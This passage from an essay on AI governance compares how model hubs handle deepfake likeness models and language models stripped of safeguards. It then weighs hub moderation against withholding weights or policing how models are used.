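| Feature | Likeness models | Language models without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
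| A label that shows the purpose | Usually the person's name | Often, because uploaders want users to find them |
| A limited group of uploaders | Yes, on Civitai | Some upload several, but the overall pattern is unclear |
| An identifiable victim | Yes | Usually not |
| A host that depends on card payments | Civitai did | Hugging Face mostly doesn't |

How the models are labeled is probably the most useful similarity between the two cases. Stokel-Walker found models on Hugging Face whose descriptions advertised offensive hacking or a lack of restrictions, so the site could have found them with a simple search. If it began removing them all, uploaders would have a reason to choose vaguer names, as uploaders of the likeness models copied from Civitai did.

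The lack of an identifiable victim makes a much bigger difference. A woman can report a model of herself and show that she never agreed to it, but nobody has the same standing to report a language model that might help an unknown person attack an unknown company. An evidence pack for that model would need to include tests of what it can do and a comparison with what the original model or a search engine already offers.

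With unrestricted language models, legitimate uses are also harder to separate from harmful ones. Security researchers may want a model that will discuss attacks, just as they use Metasploit, and novelists may want one that refuses less often. A hub can ask the person depicted in a likeness model for consent, but no single person's consent would settle whether it should host an unrestricted language model. The danger also depends more on the base model. Removing the safeguards from a weak model may add little risk, but doing the same to a much more capable one could help people commit serious crimes.

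A further difference is whether the harm adds up gradually. Suppose that 10,000 people would download a harmful model and a hub's ban stops 90% of them. If the users of a likeness model each make the same number of abusive pictures, the ban prevents 90% of the pictures. Now suppose that each user of another model has a probability p of causing a disaster. With N users acting independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

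1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a thousand, the ban reduces this chance from almost 100% to about 63%. If p is one in a million, the ban reduces it from about 1% to 0.1%, a reduction of about 90%. A partial ban can therefore be very useful against a rare disaster, but much less useful if the disaster was almost certain. The example assumes that the ban is equally effective against everyone. People planning a serious crime are probably more willing than casual users to search for another copy, so the true benefit would be smaller.

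Pressure from payment companies is the part of the Civitai case least likely to work on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face depends so little on small purchases. A government that wants the same result there would probably need to write a rule for model-sharing sites.

### Hubs, or control before release and at the point of use

The practical argument for acting through hubs is that developers can't take back the capable image models they have already released, and there are too many users to supervise, but a hub can still change what it offers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that hubs foreseeably add to the harm when they don't proactively moderate models designed for non-consensual intimate imagery. Qiwei and colleagues defend imperfect barriers in general because much harassment comes from people with little skill or patience, who may give up if abuse takes more work.

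The opposing argument is that hubs act too late, because nobody can fully recall a released adapter or the base model it depends on. On this view, a developer should assume that users will remove any safeguards built into open weights, and should decide whether the model would still be acceptable without them. If it wouldn't be, the developer should keep the weights on its own servers, where it can see prompts and correct mistakes. But keeping a model private only helps if its owner acts to stop abuse. Grok's image generator ran on the company's own systems, and people still used it to digitally undress thousands of women.

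Withholding weights would also greatly limit people who use the models legitimately. Artists would lose the ability to train private styles, and researchers would have to study a model on its owner's terms. Those who favor controlling how models are used would accept open release and pursue the people who make abusive pictures and the services that make them on request. That approach preserves more legitimate uses, but it would do little about people who make abusive pictures privately at home.

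The case for relying on hubs to moderate models is strongest when a model has a narrow purpose that its page reveals and each download avoided prevents some harm. Likeness models fit that description well. The case for acting before release is stronger when a modified model has many legitimate uses, its danger is hard to recognise from a file or a page, and one determined user could do enormous damage. A hub's decision to remove such a model after a week could matter much less than the developer's decision to publish the weights.
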